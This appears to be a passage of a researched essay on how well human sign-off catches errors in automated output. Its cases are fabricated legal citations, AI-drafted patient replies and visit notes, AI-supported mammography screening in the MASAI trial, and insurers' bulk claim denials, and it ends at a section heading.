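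Charlotin's database cannot show how many court filings contain invented citations. A false citation enters it only if someone notices, a court writes about it, and Charlotin or a contributor finds the decision. If the number of bad filings stayed the same and courts noticed 40% of them instead of 20%, the count would double. Some of the growth in 2025 must have come from better detection, because after *Mata* judges and lawyers knew what to look for. Charlotin's automated checker found at least two invented citations in a Kansas filing where the court had not established whether there were any. Other trackers use different rules. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) reached its hundredth British case in October 2026 by including suspected cases along with confirmed ones.

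Greater vigilance raises the count, so a fall in 2026 probably means that fewer filings cite cases that don't exist, unless judges have grown tired of writing about them. The fall is weaker evidence about filings that misstate real cases. Calvert (2026), in *A Ceaseless Struggle*, reports that the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi observed in February 2026 that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations or misstatements of law. In October another federal court dealt with a filer who had taken legal propositions from an AI tool in Westlaw, the leading commercial database, without confirming them. Demir, who mentions that case, also cites an earlier evaluation in which commercial legal research tools gave hallucinated answers to between 17% and 33% of queries.

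Rule-makers are responding with clearer duties for the person who signs a filing. The State Bar of California has proposed requiring lawyers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and are accurate, and Texas has proposed that signers vouch for their citations, quotations and holdings. Both proposals cover what a case says as well as whether it exists. A judge can confirm in a minute that a cited case doesn't exist, but has to read a real case to find out whether the lawyer described it accurately.

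## Doctors who sign AI-drafted messages and notes

When AI drafts a message or a note, the doctor who signs it is often the only person who checks it against the facts before someone relies on it. In court, by contrast, an opposing lawyer reads each filing and gains by finding mistakes in it.

Doctors now sign two kinds of AI-written draft. The first is a reply to a message sent through a patient portal, the website or app that patients use to contact their clinic. AI software drafts the reply, usually within a minute, and the doctor can send it, edit it or start again. The second is a visit note, the entry in the medical record that sets out what the patient reported, what the doctor found and what they decided to do. An *AI scribe* records the conversation and drafts the note, which the doctor must review and sign.

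### Twenty doctors and four wrong drafts

In 2025 Biro and colleagues published an experiment in *npj Digital Medicine* on how well doctors check drafted replies. According to PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 primary-care doctors from 13 clinical sites each received 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained errors. The researchers checked whether the doctors corrected the errors before "sending" the replies. On average the doctors missed two-thirds of the errors, so about 53 of the 80 faulty replies were "sent" uncorrected. Medical Economics' *pros and cons of ai patient portal messages* reports that all but one of the doctors sent at least one faulty reply.

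The detection rate was therefore about one in three. It might be higher in a real clinic, where doctors know their patients and a mistake can hurt someone. But more than a fifth of the drafts in the experiment were wrong. If errors are rarer in a real clinic, the rate might be lower, because doctors would have less reason to look for them.

Doctors let some errors through even after reading them. Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues (2025), in *Editing with AI*, asked nine eye surgeons in India to answer 144 common questions about cataract surgery, both from scratch and with AI drafts they could edit. The surgeons edited 34 of the 144 drafts. Answers took 52 seconds on average from scratch and 28 seconds with a draft. The drafts they edited took 50 seconds, so nearly all the time saved came from the drafts they left unchanged, which took about 21 seconds each, enough to read them once. One surgeon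 kept a draft's advice that patients wait a week before washing their hair, although he recommends two weeks, because it was "not completely wrong."

He may have been right to leave it. Other surgeons, who did not know how each answer was written, rated the AI-assisted answers as more accurate and safer. They judged 14 of the answers written from scratch to be harmful, compared with seven of those that began as editable drafts. However, the surgeons' own answers were very short, which may have lowered their ratings, and one draft included the false statement that no needle goes into the eye during surgery.

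### Longer reading, little time saved

An early field study found that AI-drafted replies saved doctors no time overall. *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication* (Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues, 2024) compared 52 doctors at the University of California San Diego who volunteered to use the drafts with 70 colleagues who did not use them. Across 10,679 replies, doctors with drafts spent 21.8% longer reading before they began to answer. Their replies were 17.9% longer, and the time they spent writing did not change significantly. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* (Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues, 2025) also found that drafts made no significant difference to total response time at a Dutch hospital.

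In San Diego, each draft ended by default with a statement that the named doctor had "reviewed and edited" it. Because the statement was there before the doctor read the draft, it is poor evidence that anyone checked.

Doctors in live trials mostly ignored the drafts. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) found that 75 health workers in New York used 19.4% of them. The system also drafted answers to the 80% of messages that never got a reply, which gave staff more to read. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians edited nearly all the drafts they used. Blind approval therefore seems less common than the experiment suggests, at least with the drafts of 2023 and 2024.

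Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, estimated how much editing AI drafts need by comparing them with replies that clinicians wrote. With small models that a hospital can run on its own computers, only 7% of a typical draft matched the clinician's reply, and the draft covered 26% of what the clinician wanted to say. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) concludes that editing a draft may take longer than writing a reply. Comparing drafts with clinicians' replies probably overstates the editing needed, because it counts a different but equally good answer as needing a rewrite.

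### Sixteen minutes a day

AI scribes do save time. *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity* (Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues, April 2026) compared 1,809 clinicians who adopted scribes with 6,772 who did not, at five American academic centers. Adopters spent 16 fewer minutes on documentation for every eight hours of scheduled patient care. They also saw about one more patient every two weeks, but their work outside scheduled hours did not fall significantly. Most adopters had chosen to use a scribe, so the tools may save less time for clinicians who are less keen. The study did not examine whether the notes were accurate.

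Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, asked doctors at the University of California, Davis to rate 356 drafts of their own visit notes. The doctors found omissions in 18% and invented content in 11.5%. They thought 5.3% contained an error that could cause serious harm if left uncorrected. In a separate set of 960 notes, doctors had left 14.9% entirely unedited. If serious errors were as common in those unedited notes as in the rated drafts, about one note in 125 overall entered the record unedited and with a serious error. Doctors probably leave the better drafts alone, which would lower that figure, but they can also miss serious errors in notes they do edit, which the figure doesn't count.

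An August 2026 audit, *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), found more errors. It ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial scribes, which produced 565 notes. AI models searched the notes for errors, and other AI checks discarded every finding they could reasonably dispute. After this filtering, 31.3% of the notes still had at least one error. Excluding invented identities and dates, which access to the patient's record might have prevented, the figure was 24.8%. Two doctors reviewed samples of the findings and upheld 32 of 33.

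The result depends heavily on what counts as an error. When Fox and colleagues gave the same AI reviewer a more lenient instruction, it accepted 79% of the suspected errors instead of 9.3%. Depending on the standard, between 28% and 97% of the notes in their sample contained an error. Doctors who sign notes also have to choose a standard, which nobody else sees.

### Errors that leave no trace

Some mistakes are obvious. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* describes an AI scribe in a Dutch-speaking clinic that transcribed the stomach drug pantoprazole as the Dutch for "plant care" and the heart drug nebivolol as "patient reports no fun."

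The errors that Fox and colleagues found are harder to notice because they read like ordinary notes. In one consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer to a question about allergies was inaudible, and the scribe recorded an aspirin allergy. A doctor who believed it might withhold aspirin from someone having a heart attack. Two of the three products described physical examinations in notes of telephone calls.

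An omission is harder still to catch, because a note that leaves out a symptom can look complete. *Evaluating the Quality and Safety of Ambient Digital Scribe Platforms* tested five products on simulated visits and found that 76.3% of errors were omissions. The signing doctor was at the visit, unlike doctors who sign denials for insurers, but has to remember what the patient said after seeing several other patients. At Davis, doctors rated their drafts a median of 3.9 hours after the visit.

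Doctors notice some of the omissions in AI-drafted notes. In *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department*, Akhlaghi, Freeman and colleagues (2026) compared transcripts, drafts and final notes for 248 visits to a Melbourne hospital. Doctors made 872 additions and 271 deletions. For 83% of the additions, the information was already in the transcript, so the scribe had transcribed it but left it out of the draft. The comparison can't count omissions that the doctors also missed.

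### Four hours of checking

Clinicians handle up to 20 messages a day, according to Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues. The table assumes a doctor who has that many, also sees 20 patients, and reads 238 words a minute, the speed Akhlaghi and colleagues assume. A patient's message is about 75 words long and a drafted reply 100 or more, while the notes in the test of five products averaged 444. The table also assumes that a visit produces a 2,000-word transcript and that confirming a fact in the patient's record takes one minute.

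| Check | Time per item | Time for 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Read the message and the drafted reply | 44 seconds | 15 minutes |
| Also confirm one fact in the record | 1 minute 44 seconds | 35 minutes |
| Read the visit note | 1 minute 52 seconds | 37 minutes |
| Also read the transcript of the visit | 10 minutes 16 seconds | 3 hours 25 minutes |

Reading every draft once takes 52 minutes a day, while checking every reply against the record and every note against its transcript takes four hours. *Leveraging large language models for generating responses to patient messages* reports that primary-care doctors typically handle about 150 inbox messages of all kinds in an hour and a half. That is 36 seconds each, which is too short even to read a patient's message and a draft.

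The 16 minutes that scribes save already account for whatever checking doctors do now. For a doctor with 20 visits a day, an extra 48 seconds checking each note would use up the whole saving.

Errors are also rare enough to make the reading feel pointless. About one draft in 19 at Davis contained a serious error. At that rate, a doctor would read for 35 minutes, on average, to encounter one. A doctor who caught only a third of them, as in the experiment with messages, would read for an hour and three-quarters for each one caught.

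### The patient loses first

The patient bears the harm from a wrong dose or an allergy missing from the note. The doctor is legally responsible for the note, but the vendor controls the scribe's design and updates. *Unseen Risks of Clinical Speech-to-Text Systems* (2026) says this division makes it harder for patients to get redress. Hospitals gain from faster work. Rotenstein and colleagues estimate that extra visits bring in about $167 a month for each clinician who adopts a scribe.

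Bad advice in a message can reach a patient within minutes, and a patient who recognizes the mistake may reply the same day. An error in a note can go unnoticed until another doctor relies on it, perhaps years later. By then other clinicians may have copied the error into later notes, making it seem better established and making it harder to trace to the person who signed the original. Legal responsibility may therefore give a doctor little extra reason to check any one note.

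### Turning omissions into something to check

If each sentence in a note links to the matching part of the recording, a doctor can check a doubtful statement without searching the whole transcript. The links don't help the doctor find omissions, because they only cover what the note includes.

*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a companion to the audit by Fox and colleagues, found that AI checkers are also poor at detecting what a note leaves out. They do better when given a list of facts from the visit and asked separately whether the note contains each one. Most of the improvement comes from requiring a verdict on every fact, and less from the list itself. The method still fails when the missing fact is restated elsewhere in the note.

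Another approach is to give the scribe video as well as sound. *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* tested such a scribe on simulated medication histories. The scribe got 46 of 2,160 details wrong, and only ten of those errors were omissions. Most of the rest were wrong entries, including a prawn allergy recorded as no known allergies, so a doctor would still have to check its notes.

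### The case for the tools

Defenders of AI scribes point out that doctors' own notes are also flawed. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* found six omissions in 50 AI drafts. When six doctors wrote notes on the same cases by hand, they left out the same items 58% of the time, which suggests that many of the omissions mattered little. One draft also described a splint that nobody had applied. Five of the six doctors deleted the error, and the least experienced left it in.

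Direct comparisons disagree, and nobody can yet say with much confidence whether AI notes are better or worse than the ones they replace. *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* compared 18 pairs of notes and rated the AI versions slightly higher overall, finding them more thorough but a little less accurate. Fox and colleagues cite a vendor's study that found invented content in 31% of its AI notes and 20% of doctors' notes on the same visits. They also cite a comparison of eleven products with 18 human note-takers, in which the human notes were better on every measure. That comparison and the study of 18 pairs used versions of the same rating scale. In an earlier study, two people who rated the same notes on that scale gave almost unrelated scores.

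The evidence that the tools make doctors' work less tiring is stronger. *Emergency Department-Centered Digital Health Transformation* describes a randomized trial in which two scribes each improved doctors' well-being. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reports that staff in one live trial of drafted messages felt less exhausted even though they saved no time. This could also help patients, since burned-out doctors report making more medical errors, according to *Beyond Time Saved*. But some of the relief may come from checking less. The eye surgeons in India found writing from scratch the most demanding way to answer, and when they had drafts they could edit, they left three in four unchanged.

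## Mammograms read with AI

Breast-cancer screening programs count the cancers that their radiologists miss, whereas nobody routinely counts the errors that doctors leave in AI-drafted notes. Swedish researchers used that count of missed cancers to test AI in a trial of more than 100,000 women. Checking mammograms takes a lot of work for each cancer found, because radiologists detect cancer in only about five of every 1,000 women they screen. Review still worked in the trial, so it does not always fail when checking takes a lot of work.

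A screening mammogram is a set of X-rays, normally two of each breast. In most European countries two radiologists read every set, according to *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations*. A consensus meeting or an arbitrator then decides whether to *recall* the woman for further tests. A false alarm is a recall that finds no cancer.

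The software gives each mammogram a risk score and marks suspicious areas. It does not make mammograms cheaper, since each one still needs a patient, a machine and an operator. It also does not increase the number of examinations, which depends on how many women the program invites, whereas courts have received more false citations and doctors more drafts to read because of AI.

Lång, Josefsson and colleagues assume in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading in the Mammography Screening* that a radiologist reads 50 examinations an hour. At that pace, standard double reading in the Swedish trial took more than eight hours of radiologists' time for each cancer found.

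### Cancers that appear between screenings

Further tests reveal a false alarm, but a missed cancer can take years to surface. An *interval cancer* is one diagnosed after a clear screening and before the next one, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. These cancers are often more advanced or aggressive than those found at screening, so most of the harm from a miss falls on the woman. Registries record the diagnoses, and for *AI-integrated Screening to Replace Double Reading of Mammograms*, Danish researchers followed each examination in national databases for up to 24 months.

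Some interval cancers show no visible signs on the earlier mammogram, even in hindsight. *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025) re-examined the earlier mammograms of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers. Radiologists saw signs of cancer in 37 of the women (31%) and none in the other 82. A single interval cancer is therefore weak evidence that the radiologist misread the earlier images. In a large randomized trial, though, cancers that nobody could have seen should be about equally common in both groups, so the total number of interval cancers in each group is a fair way to compare two methods of reading.

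### The MASAI trial

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial, or MASAI, enrolled 105,934 women at four sites in southwest Sweden between April 2021 and December 2022. A computer randomly assigned them to AI-supported reading or standard double reading.

In the AI group, a program called Transpara gave each examination a score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read each examination that scored 1 to 9, and two read each of those that scored 10, about 7% of the total. The radiologists could see the score from the start. For scores of 8 and above, the program also marked suspicious areas. Radiologists were told to read the images before turning the marks on, and to recall every woman in the top 1% of risk unless the AI was obviously wrong.

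| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analyzed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |

In *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*, Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) reported that screening with AI required 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, with almost no change in false alarms. Reading time per cancer found fell from more than eight hours to about three and a half. Most of the additional cancers were small and had not spread to the lymph nodes.

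The interval-cancer results followed in January 2026, when Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double* that AI-supported reading was "non-inferior," meaning that the data ruled out anything worse than a limit set in advance. Because AI saves so much reading, the researchers had chosen to accept up to 20% more interval cancers in the AI group, a ratio of 1.20. The observed ratio was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of true values compatible with the data) from 0.65 to 1.18. AI-supported reading met the criterion because the upper end of that interval was below 1.20.

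The trial did not show that AI reduces interval cancers. Its results are consistent with anything from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase, and an 18% increase would mean about 17 more interval cancers among the 53,000 women in the AI group. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) nevertheless reports a 12% reduction as a finding. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, correctly calls the difference nonsignificant.

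Random assignment should have given both groups about the same number of cancers. Radiologists found 76 more at screening in the AI group, but only 11 fewer appeared afterward. Many of the other 65 would presumably have surfaced at the next screening or later. Some might never have caused harm, and finding such cancers, known as *overdiagnosis*, leads to needless treatment. Each group had three cases of the mildest grade of ductal carcinoma in situ, an early cancer confined to the milk ducts. The AI group had 29 cases of the intermediate grade, compared with 20 in the other group.

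Sensitivity, the share of known cancers that screening finds, was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without. Overdiagnosis would also inflate this measure. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, notes that MASAI did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer. The trial also tested only one AI system with one type of machine in one country, and most of the radiologists were experienced.

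Programs elsewhere report similar gains, though without random assignment. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* describes a German study of 463,094 women in which screening found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it. In Denmark, detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000, while false alarms and the reading workload both fell by about a third.

### When the AI is wrong

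*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale of suspicion. The researchers told them that an AI had suggested a category for each mammogram. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave them reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologist's experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
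|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The experiment shows that even experts can defer to AI, but it probably overstates how often they do. The AI was fictitious, it was wrong far more often than real systems are, and no patient's care depended on the answers. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a later study of brain scans, found that false AI marks strongly influenced inexperienced readers but not very experienced ones.

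A study published in July 2026 suggests that a cancer the AI misses is more dangerous than false alarms like those the brain-scan readers faced. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes how ten British readers examined 60 cases without AI and again six weeks later with it, while cameras tracked their eyes. On the 14 cancers that the AI missed, the typical reader's detection rate fell from 71% to 39%. Readers also looked at those images slightly less often and for less time. But when the AI marked healthy tissue, they cleared more of the healthy women than they had without it. The test was small and included an unusually high share of AI errors, so the size of the drop may not carry over to clinics.

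### Why rare cancers are easy to miss

People miss more targets when targets are rare, even without AI. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner showed this in 2005 with volunteers who searched images of baggage. When the researchers cut the share of bags containing a target from 50% to 1%, the miss rate rose fourfold, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*.

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, found a similar pattern among breast radiologists. Over nine months they slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal work, where about 1% of cases then had cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. Six of them later read all 100 images in one sitting and missed 12%. The second reading was in a laboratory, so rarity may not explain the whole difference, but seven of the 15 cancers missed at the hospital were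 found by all six readers.

Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*. When targets are rare, searchers can tell them from their surroundings about as well as when they are common, but need more evidence before reporting one. They found no sign that professionals are less susceptible to this effect than novices.

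Most remedies have had disappointing results. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes experiments by Wolfe and colleagues in which neither working in pairs nor being forced to slow down helped. Short bursts of frequent targets helped but also increased false alarms.

The AI score in MASAI works somewhat like those bursts, because it concentrates the cancers in one group of examinations. Among the first 40,000 women in the AI group, radiologists found cancer in one in 14 examinations that scored 10, but in only one in 5,000 that scored 1 to 7. Lång and colleagues designed the trial to make use of this, expecting that radiologists who knew the score would be more suspicious of high-risk images and less likely to raise false alarms on low-risk ones.

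In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024) tested both influences on 758 mammograms, half of them from women with cancer. The radiologists who first read these images in ordinary screening had caught 61% of the cancers and correctly cleared 98% of the healthy women. When study radiologists read them as a batch, they caught 81% and cleared 67%. With AI they cleared 86%, and the average time for a double reading fell from 21 seconds to 13, but they caught only 75% of the cancers. They missed 39 cancers they had caught without AI and caught 16 they had missed.

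### Which safeguards matter

Double reading is meant to provide two separate opinions, and Germany's program requires two independent radiologists, according to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. But independence between radiologists cannot explain the MASAI result, because a single radiologist read more than nine in ten examinations in the AI group, and any second radiologist could see the first one's verdict. Sánchez cites an experiment in which wrong advice misled doctors about as much whether they thought it came from a human expert or from AI, so seeing another radiologist's verdict carries a risk similar to that of seeing AI advice.

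Hiding the AI's findings from the radiologist has not produced better results either. Hernström and colleagues cite two earlier studies that found only 4–5% more cancers than double reading. In one, radiologists saw the AI's findings only at the consensus meeting. The studies used different software, so the comparison is only rough. The AI reads the mammograms without input from the radiologist, and that may be the independence that matters.

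Under a fixed protocol, the score determines how many radiologists read an examination, and no radiologist may skip one because it is low-risk. But the radiologists whom Evans and colleagues tested also had to read every image, and they missed three in ten cancers. Requiring radiologists to open an image doesn't ensure that they search it carefully. The MASAI protocol probably helped more by assigning the second reader to the examinations most likely to show cancer than by preventing skipping.

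Outcome data protect women mainly by showing when a screening system works badly. Older detection software, which marked suspicious areas without modern AI, increased false alarms and costs. Lång and colleagues report that its use in screening "could ultimately not be justified." The researchers could have halted the MASAI trial if detection in the AI group had fallen to three cancers per 1,000 women.

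The data are less useful for keeping an individual radiologist alert, because they arrive up to two years later and many interval cancers were never visible on the screening mammogram. Faster feedback could do harm. Caruso and colleagues found that searchers who learned the result after every image became more reluctant to report rare targets, probably because they were repeatedly told there was nothing to find.

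The evidence about how it matters who pays is the weakest, because MASAI did not compare payers. Sweden's public health system funds both screening and cancer treatment. Treatment costs more at later stages, so the system saves money when radiologists catch a cancer early, which gives it a reason to pay for second readers and long trials. But the radiologists reading the mammograms don't receive those savings, and a public payer short of radiologists may also be tempted to cut reading too far.

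### Is the AI simply accurate enough?

Perhaps the safeguards matter little and the AI is just good at finding cancer. *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations from the European Society of Breast Imaging, cites a test in which one system working alone outperformed 61% of 101 radiologists. In the first MASAI results, 85% of the cancers found in the AI group had a score of 10.

The AI's accuracy probably explains most of the gain in detection. Suppose that it misses ten of every 100 cancers. If radiologists' detection of those ten falls from 71% to 39% because the AI didn't mark them, as in the eye-tracking study, they miss about three more. Total detection still rises if the AI's marks help them find four more of the other 90. If the AI missed 40 in 100, radiologists would miss about 13 more and could offset that only by finding more of the remaining 60.

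It does not explain the low number of false alarms. Of the first 2,875 women who scored 10, radiologists recalled 416 and found cancer in 208. Recalling everyone with that score would have meant nearly seven times as many recalls. Human review therefore helps most when the AI raises a false alarm, and the experiments suggest it helps much less when the AI misses a cancer. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, a Norwegian study, found that a newer version of Transpara gave the top score to 93.5% of cancers found at screening but only 44.5% of interval cancers, barely changed from the older version. MASAI had no group whose mammograms were read by AI alone, so it cannot show how women would fare without the radiologist.

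The trial also cannot show what happens after years of use. The gain in detection was 20% in the first 80,000 women and 29% in the whole trial, and Hernström and colleagues suggest that radiologists may have come to trust the AI more. Greater trust could later make them less careful. Sánchez cites a Polish study of 19 doctors whose clinics introduced AI for colonoscopies. Before the change, they found precancerous growths in 28.4% of the colonoscopies they did without AI. Afterward they found them in 22.4%, though other changes over the same months may have contributed.

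### Liability and false alarms

Radiologists make the final decision, so they are largely responsible for a missed cancer. Lång and colleagues say this arrangement meets established legal requirements, while the law on AI that reads alone remains uncertain. This helps explain why radiologists still read the lowest-risk examinations, where finding one cancer takes about 100 hours.

According to Sánchez, a doctor may be liable for following a wrong AI recommendation or for rejecting a correct one. The body that handles negligence claims for England's National Health Service has received its first claims in which AI may have played a part. Once a high score is on file, a radiologist who clears the woman takes a personal risk, while an unnecessary recall is much less likely to lead to a claim. Liability is therefore likely to push radiologists toward more unnecessary recalls.

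Radiologists in the MASAI trial could have recalled women defensively, but most did not. Among the first 40,000 women in the AI group, the software flagged 490 as extra high risk. Radiologists recalled 189 of them, despite being instructed to recall every flagged woman unless the flag was an obvious error. Recalling the other 301 would have raised the group's total recalls by 35%. Sánchez calls the idea that AI increases defensive testing an untested hypothesis. Swedish radiologists recall few women by international standards, so radiologists in countries with higher recall rates may not show the same restraint.

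## Insurance denials signed in bulk

Many American states require a doctor to review a claim before a health insurer refuses it on medical grounds. The insurer employs that doctor and usually saves money when a claim is wrongly refused, while the patient bears the consequences. A radiologist who misses a cancer, by contrast, risks a negligence claim.

### 300,000 refusals in two months

In 2023 ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, described a system at Cigna, one of the largest American insurers, called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis." Software compared each claim with Cigna's list of the tests and procedures it accepts for each illness, and marked the claim for refusal if the procedure did not match the diagnosis. Cigna's medical directors, the doctors who review its claims, then signed the refusals in batches without opening the patients' files. One former Cigna doctor said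 it took ten seconds to sign 50.

Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way, taking an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One doctor refused 121,000 claims in that time. Every month, Cigna sent its medical directors a scorecard showing how many of these cases each had cleared.

Refusing a claim the ordinary way, with a nurse screening it before a doctor reviews it, can cost an insurer a few hundred dollars. At $150 an hour, 1.2 seconds of a doctor's time costs five cents. Alan Muney, the former pediatrician who developed PxDx, said Cigna had previously found it cheaper to pay small claims than to review them. In 2014 the company considered adding to PxDx a nerve test that it had been covering without review. Its staff estimated that this would produce 17,800 refusals a year and save $2.4 million, and Cigna added the test.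 The estimated saving was about $135 per refusal, less than an ordinary review would have cost.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors reject claims without examining them. Cigna (2023) described PxDx as a simple process that speeds up payments to doctors. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Cigna says 4th lawsuit still shows no evidence of improper claim denials*, the company also argued that patients have already been treated by the time of the review, that most pay nothing extra after a refusal, and that PxDx is "not powered by AI." Whether PxDx uses AI makes little difference here, because a simple lookup list can also produce refusals faster than a doctor can examine them.

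RACmonitor's *ProPublica Report on Bulk Medical Claim Denials Misses the Mark* defends the matching by pointing out that Medicare and many other insurers have rules about which diagnoses justify which tests. That is a fair defense of the list, but it doesn't justify the way doctors sign the denials. A doctor's signature adds nothing if the list settles the claim, and 1.2 seconds is too little time for a medical judgment if the claim needs one.

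### Who pays for a wrong refusal

Nick van Terheyden's doctor suspected a vitamin D deficiency and ordered a blood test, which confirmed it. Cigna refused to pay the $350 bill, saying the test was not medically necessary. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency. Van Terheyden then asked for an external review. Seven months after the test, a doctor from outside Cigna read his medical record and found the test justified, and Cigna eventually paid.

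Van Terheyden is a physician, and most patients would find an appeal harder than he did. Suppose an appeal takes six hours of collecting records, writing letters and making calls, and the patient values an hour at $30. The appeal then costs $180 in time, so appealing a $350 bill is worthwhile only if the chance of winning is above 51%. Cigna estimated that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx refusal.

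Suppose an appeal costs the insurer $300 to handle and every patient who appeals a wrong refusal wins. If 5% appeal, wrongly refusing a $350 claim costs the insurer an average of 0.05 × ($350 + $300) = $32.50, while correcting the mistake at the start would cost the full $350. The insurer therefore saves an average of $317.50 when its doctor misses the error, and it would have no financial reason to look for such errors even if checking were free. It would have one only if more than about 54% of patients appealed. Fines, lawsuits and lost customers would lower that threshold, but only if the insurer expected them.

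### The nH Predict lawsuit

UnitedHealth is in court over nH Predict, a tool from its subsidiary naviHealth that is used in its Medicare Advantage plans. These plans are the privately run alternative to traditional Medicare, the federal insurance program that mainly covers people over 65. The tool compares a patient with about six million others and predicts how many days of care the patient should need (Potter, 2026, *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*).

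Gene Lokken, who was 91, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealth paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. His estate and other plaintiffs allege that the company used a tool called nH Predict in place of doctors to cut off care. They also allege that only about 0.2% of patients appealed such refusals, and that about 90% of those appeals succeeded. UnitedHealth says it is a "faulty premise" that the tool makes coverage decisions.

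No court has ruled on who is right. Judge John Tunheim dismissed several claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. He let the contract claims proceed because the plan documents promised that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. The case therefore depends on who made them, and the plaintiffs don't have to prove that the tool's predictions were bad.

In *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), a magistrate judge in the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota told UnitedHealth to hand over documents about how nH Predict works, whether its designers meant it to replace doctors, and how the company rewarded staff who made care recommendations. She did not require the source code. She also cited a 2024 Senate staff report, which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for post-acute care (care after a hospital stay) more than doubled after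 it began using naviHealth and nH Predict. That finding comes from outside the lawsuit, but a higher denial rate doesn't establish that the additional denials were wrong.

Potter, a former Cigna executive who now criticizes the industry, also describes internal naviHealth documents that set a 2023 target of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the days the tool predicted. Staff who missed the target risked discipline. If that is accurate, employees who disagreed with the tool had a personal reason to keep quiet.

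The case cannot go to trial before about December 2027. In August 2026 the two sides were arguing over whether UnitedHealth could add a late defense, according to *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026). The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gives the plaintiffs until December 31, 2026, to ask the court to treat the case as a class action.

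### Why an overturn rate is not an error rate

Potter cites figures from the health-policy research group KFF for all Medicare Advantage plans in 2023. The plans made nearly 50 million decisions on *prior authorization*, the insurer's approval of a treatment before the patient receives it. They refused 3.2 million requests. Patients or their doctors appealed about 12% of the refusals, and the plans reversed more than 80% of the refusals that were appealed.

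About 384,000 refusals led to an appeal, and the plans reversed roughly 307,000 of them, which is about 80% of the appealed refusals but only 10% of all refusals. Nobody reexamined the other 2.8 million, so the overall error rate could be anywhere from about 10%, if all of those were right, to about 98%, if all of them were wrong.

Patients are probably more likely to appeal when they have a strong case, which would make the overturn rate among appealed denials higher than the error rate among all denials. But some patients with strong cases are too ill to appeal or don't know they can. A reversal also doesn't always mean the first decision was a mistake, since the doctor may have sent missing records with the appeal.

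The "90% error rate" that critics attribute to nH Predict has the same problem in a more extreme form. On the plaintiffs' own numbers, 10,000 refusals would lead to 20 appeals and 18 reversals, and the other 9,980 patients would never get a second decision. To measure the error rate, independent doctors would have to review a random sample of all refusals, appealed or not. They would probably find many errors. In a 2022 report cited in Bloomberg Government's *Medicare AI Pilot Program's Lack of Details Worries Critics*, a federal inspector general found that Medicare Advantage insurers routinely refused care that met Medicare's criteria.

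### A reason to check and the means to check

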